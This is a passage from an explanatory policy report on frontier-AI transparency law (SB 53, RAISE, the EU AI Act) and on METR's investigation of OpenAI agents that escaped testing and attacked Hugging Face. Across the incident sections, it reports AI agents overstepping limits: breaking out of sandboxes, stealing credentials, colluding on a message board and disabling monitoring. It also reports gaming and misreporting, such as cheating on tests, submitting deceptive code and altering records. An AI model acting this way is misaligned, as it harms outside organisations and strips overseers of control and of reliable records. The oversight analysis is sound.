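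Finally, OpenAI chooses the categories, writes the graders' instructions, uses its own models as graders and holds the records that would prove a forecast wrong. Public registration lets outsiders check when OpenAI made a forecast, but not the rate OpenAI reports afterwards. An independent party could check that rate by running the frozen graders, and a grader from another company, on a sample of real conversations. Without access to those conversations, an outsider can still make a rough estimate from WildChat. If that estimate were 50 times higher than OpenAI's forecast for an ordinary chat behavior such as harassment, the outsider could ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

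## State laws in the United States: California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI published most of the information in the GPT-5.6 system card voluntarily, but state law now requires some of the card's contents. California has regulated developers' safety documents for the most advanced models since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature had passed to prevent catastrophic harm from very large models, and asked a group of experts for a policy framework instead. A California Assembly committee called the bill that followed, SB 53, "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 became law on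 29 September 2025.

### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, these are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that rule, pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 on six trillion tokens took

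6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 1% of the threshold. The law therefore doesn't reach one of the models that outsiders can study most thoroughly.

Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a closed model, because most large companies disclose little about their computing power. A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model that its developer trained efficiently. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify which models the law covers.

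SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. A startup with $100 million in revenue could release a frontier model without publishing how it assessed the risks. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

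### What the developer has to describe

Most of the required information concerns "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

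| Document | Who must provide it | Who sees it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed every year | Large developers | Public | The company's procedures |
| Basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Public | The model, in outline |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Public | The model and the company's procedures |
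| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | The model and the company's procedures |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | What a model did |

The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside evaluators. The company sets its own thresholds. It must follow the framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can see when a company weakens a commitment, although the law doesn't stop it from doing so.

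With a new model, a developer must provide its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps it took under its framework.

The summary that California requires could fit on one page. A developer might write that it had tested the model for biological and cyber risks, found both below its thresholds, and used no outside evaluators. The law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and a developer can report that none did. It is unclear whether California would accept such a thin summary, but the statute sets no minimum length, sample size or standard of evidence.

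### The GPT-5.6 card as a legal document

SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a system card. If OpenAI used enough computing power on GPT-5.6 Sol for the law to apply, the July card could serve as its transparency report.

The card is much more informative than the one-page version. A reader could predict from its capability ratings and outside tests that Sol would find real software flaws but would probably struggle to turn them into a complete attack on a well-defended system.

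The passages that best predict everyday misbehavior go beyond what SB 53 clearly requires. Deleting the wrong virtual machines is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could probably have left out the stories about the deleted machines and the copied credentials, as well as the harassment forecast, and still complied.

The law is even less useful for verification, because it doesn't require a developer to identify the snapshot it tested, give a failure rate or describe a test well enough for someone else to repeat it. Readers can confirm the languages and types of output by using the product. They can also partly check the role of outside evaluators, because some, including METR, publish their own findings on Sol. But the cybersecurity rating depends on tests that the public can't run.

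A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. This could help when one product name covers several models, and OpenAI published a supplement when it updated Sol in August. But each large developer decides for itself whether a modification is substantial, and explains how in its own framework. A company might decide that a new filter or standing instruction isn't substantial, even if it changes how often the product gives dangerous help.

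### Models and incidents that the public doesn't see

The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available for others to use. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need one, and the research model that led the July attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. For such models, SB 53 relies on the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

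Confidentiality lets a company be franker with the state than with its competitors, but it also means that Hugging Face could not have read a summary about OpenAI's research model. The law allows officials to share incident reports with other parts of government, but it has no procedure for warning a private company that may be in danger.

The July attack may not qualify as a "critical safety incident". Two of the law's four definitions require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California could argue that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and that the attack revealed such a risk. OpenAI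 could reply that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and that nobody was hurt.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but later came to favor a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where possible, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation. Unlike the STREAM checklist, the law doesn't call for an independent party to see the redacted details, so a reader usually has to trust the developer's reason.

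SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents or failure to follow their own frameworks. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines.

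A watchdog can compare a company's published framework with its system card, but SB 53 gives the watchdog no way to obtain the company's evidence or collect a fine. In February 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an accusation based on such a comparison for a new OpenAI model.

The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who has seen an alarming test result can tell the state that a published summary is misleading, which nobody could learn from the summary alone.

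### Training-data summaries

Another California law, AB 2013, covers far more models. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before making a system available to Californians. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

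xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it was unconstitutional. Whatever the merits of that argument, a summary of the data would be a weak guide to safety, since even models trained on identical data can refuse different requests. It might be more useful for copyright disputes, or for judging whether a model had seen the questions in a test.

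### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, bases its case for California's approach on what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence while leaving room to change course.

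The "trust" means letting companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the technical expertise, and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify what the companies tell them. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

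SB 53 provides few ways to verify what developers say about their models. It gives no agency the right to test a model, order an audit or demand the results behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate with subpoenas, but that is a slow way to check a document that may be out of date within a few weeks.

The law also gives companies an incentive to be vague. If a company promises to have a person review every severe alert within an hour, an investigator can check its logs, and California can fine it under SB 53 for missing the deadline. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "robust monitoring". SparkCognition gained a similar advantage in its patent application by not claiming a level of performance. California could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum level of detail, perhaps starting with the items in STREAM, but companies would then have less freedom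 to adapt, which was one of the reasons for trusting them with the design.

Critics who find the law too weak say that legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability. Companies worry about confidentiality and the cost of writing reports. Cost is a poor objection for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, several of which already publish 30,000-word documents. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, and legislators acknowledged in the act that releasing incident reports and internal risk assessments could endanger the public. That danger is a reason to limit sensitive evidence to a few qualified people, who can still check it.

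Finding those people may be difficult because the state and the companies it has to check are hiring from the same small group. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers will also have to register with the state, which should settle some doubts about whom the law covers.

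The shorter deadline could help officials respond while an attack is still spreading, but only if the developer has noticed it. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents about a week after it began. A duty to monitor unreleased models closely might have brought a warning sooner than a shorter reporting deadline would have.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Until then, all three states depend mainly on companies' own reports.

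An annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. An auditor can check a year of records to see whether staff followed the framework. But a snapshot may be deployed for only a month, as the July version of Sol was in ChatGPT. To check what a company published about that snapshot, the auditor would need the old weights, the settings and filters in use at the time, and the original test results. The public would also need to see enough of the audit to know which claims the auditor had checked.

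### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Public nuisance is interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim is about the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so it doesn't depend on a false statement. The unfair competition claim is the one that could let the state enforce a company's safety promises.

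According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

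Failing to follow a published safety framework also violates SB 53. California could cite that violation in a suit under its older Unfair Competition Law, because courts can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. The older law has advantages for the state because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk and doesn't require proof that a company intended to deceive. OpenAI says the leaders handling an outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board. That might help OpenAI claim good faith under SB 53, but it is a weaker defense to a charge of misleading the public.

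A court can enforce a specific promise more easily than a vague one. A claim that a test environment keeps agents off the internet is false if agents reach it. The system card's statement that rates of unrequested action "remain low" is much harder to disprove, because nobody has said what rate would be high. In October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had secured concessions from OpenAI during the company's restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A court would need something more specific to decide whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

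The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The other remedies could matter more, since the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits.

The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not published. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, so the public record left out about two-thirds of them. The count doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and the two figures may be based on different definitions.

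The state says it is still missing most of the evidence. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. The spokesperson also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

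On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other private organizations used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. If courts allow such cases, enforcement would no longer depend entirely on the attorney general. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which will be difficult for someone who only read a misleading system card.

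Lawsuits could also make companies less candid. As Boone reports, Bonta's case cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less would have been safer. SB 53 prevents companies from withdrawing the required summaries, but it doesn't clearly protect voluntary passages such as the incident stories in the GPT-5.6 card, which were more informative than the summaries about how the model would behave.

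## The European Union's AI Act: documents for the regulator

California's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI's records after the attack on Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to write documents for a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Three readers

The Act calls a company that develops and offers a model its "provider". Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write for three kinds of reader:

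| Reader | Document | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on request | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Intended tasks, architecture, training method, origin of the data, computing power, energy use, testing |
| Companies that build products on the model | Information for integration (Annex XII) | Capabilities and limits, acceptable uses, types of input and output, how to connect the model to other software |
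| Public | Summary of training data | Main sources of the training content, on the AI Office's template |

Providers that release their weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two documents, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

Most of this documentation describes how a model is made. The technical documentation has to cover testing and its results, but for ordinary models Annex XI doesn't specify which tests to run or how to report them. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on a model should learn what inputs the model accepts, but Annex XII doesn't entitle it to a failure rate. The public summary may help copyright holders, but, as in California, a list of data sources is a weak guide to a model's behavior.

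### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about an eighth of the Act's threshold.

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its chapter on safety and security is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a provider may show compliance in other ways.

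The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update that threshold. Otherwise the AI Office could receive long reports on models that are far from the most capable.

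### Inside the Model Report

Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report starts with the model's architecture, training, capabilities and propensities, and lists the versions that the signatory sells or uses. It also explains how the signatory intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and which topics it should refuse to help with. The report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message.

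An official can use this information to tell a malfunction from intended behavior. The list of versions also helps when one product name covers several snapshots, although the Code doesn't require a fingerprint of the weights.

In the risk analysis, which comes next, every provider has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider describes how the harm might happen and estimates its probability and severity. The Code lists propensities that could contribute, including "colluding" with other AI systems. This list came out a year before OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face, and it gave providers reason to test what many copies of a model do when they can communicate. The alignment tests in the GPT-5.6 system card did not examine this.

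The Code allows vague estimates, such as a score of "moderate" or a probability of "unlikely". These words are no more useful for prediction than the "low" rates in OpenAI's system card.

The requirements for evaluations are much stricter and overlap heavily with the STREAM checklist. The provider must report all results relevant to systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and any comparison with humans. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more if the AI Office asks.

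Random selection stops a provider from showing only flattering examples, but five is a small number. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples. The chance that five random samples would include at least one attempt is

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%.

OpenAI's monitor flagged serious unauthorized actions in 0.135% of Sol's simulated coding tasks. Five samples would have less than a 1% chance of including such an action. The AI Office would have to ask for about 2,200 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

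Providers normally need independent outside evaluators as well. These evaluators should get suitable access, which can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more for most tests. The Model Report includes their findings as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. A provider may go without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call, and finds nobody qualified. It must then explain this in the report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

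Another exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no foreseeable new way to cause harm and no "known differences" in propensities that could materially raise the risk. A provider that has barely tested a propensity may meet this last condition only because it doesn't know of a difference.

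The provider then has to justify its decision to release the model. It explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It also lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For example, a provider that argues its model can't complete an attack on a well-defended network might have to add that the argument fails if users give the model far more computing time, or if hundreds of copies work together. An official could then watch for those conditions.

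The provider also gives officials its plans for developing the model over the next six months and describes how later versions may differ, information that few companies would want their competitors to read.

A provider must update the report when something materially undermines its justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

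The July attack closely fits the last of these examples, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI revised a report on Sol for the AI Office.

### What the public receives

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, a signatory publishes only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The summary has to give only a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment.

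| | Model Report | System card from OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone |
| Who decides what goes in | Mostly the Code | Mostly the developer |
| Main subject | Systemic risks | Systemic risks and everyday misbehavior |
| Samples from tests | Random | Chosen by the developer, if any |
| Future plans | Required | Optional |

The system card is less complete than the Model Report but may be more useful to a customer, because a report on systemic risk could easily omit everyday misbehavior such as Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines. A provider could combine the advantages of both documents by publishing most of its Model Report. The Code even allows the provider to notify the AI Office through a public link.

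The Code may help the public more through its rules on testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version, including its chain of thought and a variant with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms improve on terms of service that discourage benchmarking. But providers write the selection criteria, so the rules don't help a critic whom every provider turns down.

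### What the AI Office can check

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*).

To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can require corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market. A provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

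The AI Office could use these powers to answer questions that a reader of the GPT-5.6 card can't. To find out whether shortcuts inflated Sol's ExploitGym score, it could ask for the scorer used for the published figure and a few hundred random transcripts, then count how many solutions were shortcuts. If doubts remained, it could rerun the tasks. It could also ask for the rates of unauthorized action that OpenAI showed only in a chart, and find out whether the tested snapshot was the one customers were using.

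Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, so the records can outlast short-lived products like the July version of Sol. But the list of required records doesn't include the weights. If a provider has deleted an old snapshot, officials can check the paperwork but can't repeat the tests.

Checking also requires enough staff. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring to attract specialists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders that raises the concern again. The signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims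 about computing power and test results.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had also reported that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

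Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in October without naming the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

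By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's public disclosures don't reliably give even the number of incidents.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation or found a violation.

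An attack like the one in July would be more clearly reportable under the Code than under California's law. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. But like New York's deadline, this one helps only if the provider notices the attack, and the Code can't settle whether the Act applies to the test.

### The research exemption

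Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Some lawyers argue that both companies' incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

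For Sol, the timing favors the Commission. OpenAI had made the model generally available two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so if the release included the EU, Sol was already on the market there. The agents ran with some safeguards switched off, but the Code generally counts such versions as part of the same model. It also applies a provider's duties throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI could reply that this test was research, and that Sol agents were a small minority of those involved and didn't lead the attack.

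The research model that did lead it is a harder case, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out an argument for covering some models that stay inside a company:

1. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based.
2. It covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
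3. A company that lets its own staff in the EU use a system may therefore be covered, even if it never sells the system.
4. The research exemption applies only if the company developed and deployed the system for the sole purpose of scientific research.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls the question open. On this reading, the Act would still not cover testing done before internal use begins. The Commission would need to know whether OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the research model, and for what.

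The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model used only internally, if it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a model that writes much of the code for a company's next product could be essential to that product, and one that breaks into other people's computers could affect their rights.

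Article 2(8) also states that its exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission could point out that Hugging Face's production servers were in the real world, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the laboratory, so OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on this point.

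The practical case for exempting research is the same as the case for not writing a system card for every discarded version. It assumes that the experiment stays in the laboratory. If the exemption also covers experiments that escape, the AI Office will receive its most detailed reports on released models with their safeguards in place, but may have no right to ask about a less protected model that has already attacked someone.

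### Choices that look technical

Even where the Act clearly applies, providers make many of the decisions that determine what a report concludes. Under the Code, each provider defines its own tiers of risk and has to justify them. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. Two companies can follow these rules and still set different limits on acceptable risk.

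Martino Lena argues that providers also choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers aren't obliged to present these as choices, so a value judgment can pass for a technical detail. The first example is OpenAI's decision, in its GPT-6 Astra system card, to count refusals as successes in capability tests, on the assumption that the model could have done the dangerous tasks it refused.

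If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, OpenAI's rule counts the refusals as successes and gives a score of 70%. Counting refusals as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 57%. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one for a dangerous capability, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could mistake a model that refuses often for one that has become much more capable.

OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring has become, but they can't settle how much difficulty is acceptable.

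Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgments are unavoidable. Providers would have to say where each of their decisions falls in it and give the principles behind each decision, but they could still decide as they liked. Officials could compare companies, notice which regularly made unusual choices, and challenge their reasons.

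The Code already requires some of this information. A provider must tell the AI Office how it scored its evaluations, so OpenAI's rule on refusals should appear in a Model Report. The taxonomy would add a common structure and make it harder to hide such a choice in a description of methods, but it wouldn't stop a provider from openly choosing a lax threshold.

A stricter regulator could set the thresholds itself, but Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic while the technology is changing so fast. Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the Code's drafting, has since defended California's flexible approach on similar grounds. If a law had made the original format of the virology test in OpenAI's o3 report the standard, regulators would have missed the improvement over o1.

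That objection is much weaker against rules about what to report. The number of trials, the exact model snapshot, and the counts of successes, failures and refusals will still be useful when today's tests are obsolete. With those three counts, an official can calculate Astra's score under any of the scoring rules without first agreeing with OpenAI about what a refusal means.

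## Outside investigators with inside access: METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, staff from METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, examined internal records at OpenAI and Anthropic that neither company has published. Unlike the EU's AI Office, METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it had to ask for them, and both companies agreed.

### Six days at OpenAI

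Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

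The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier message boards and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

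The agreement also excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Those answers would be the most useful for predicting the next incident.

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its full reasoning, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each data set.

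### How much was missing?

An investigator who sees only what a company selects can reach a wrong conclusion even if every document is genuine. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered.

To find out, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI later matched three more. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

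On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for the board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, attributed six more to agents in the set, and could not match the last one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages from agents missing from the set. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had also altered some of the records, so the investigators had to check the records before relying on them.

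If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR could have published only a heavily qualified account based on a minority of the evidence. OpenAI and the investigators learned from the random sample how much was missing. Any auditor with two independent records of the same events can use this method, and no one has to suspect the company of hiding something.

### Reading with GPT-5.6 Sol

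Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. In each one, Sol went through every transcript looking for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other Sol agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, followed some back into the transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions. The estimate of about 700 attackers came from one of these sweeps. In another, Sol looked for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

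Sol made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The agent that summarized this episode didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

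Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Repeating some of the sweeps with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor's service, but a model with public weights could run on OpenAI's own computers.

The Sol agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps. Their findings are therefore strongest for behavior that left many traces, such as the cooperation on the message board and the agents' interest in how the scorer worked, and weaker for rare or subtle behavior. The sweeps found only modest examples of agents deceiving people, but the investigators could not rule out a few much more serious ones.

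### What OpenAI could remove

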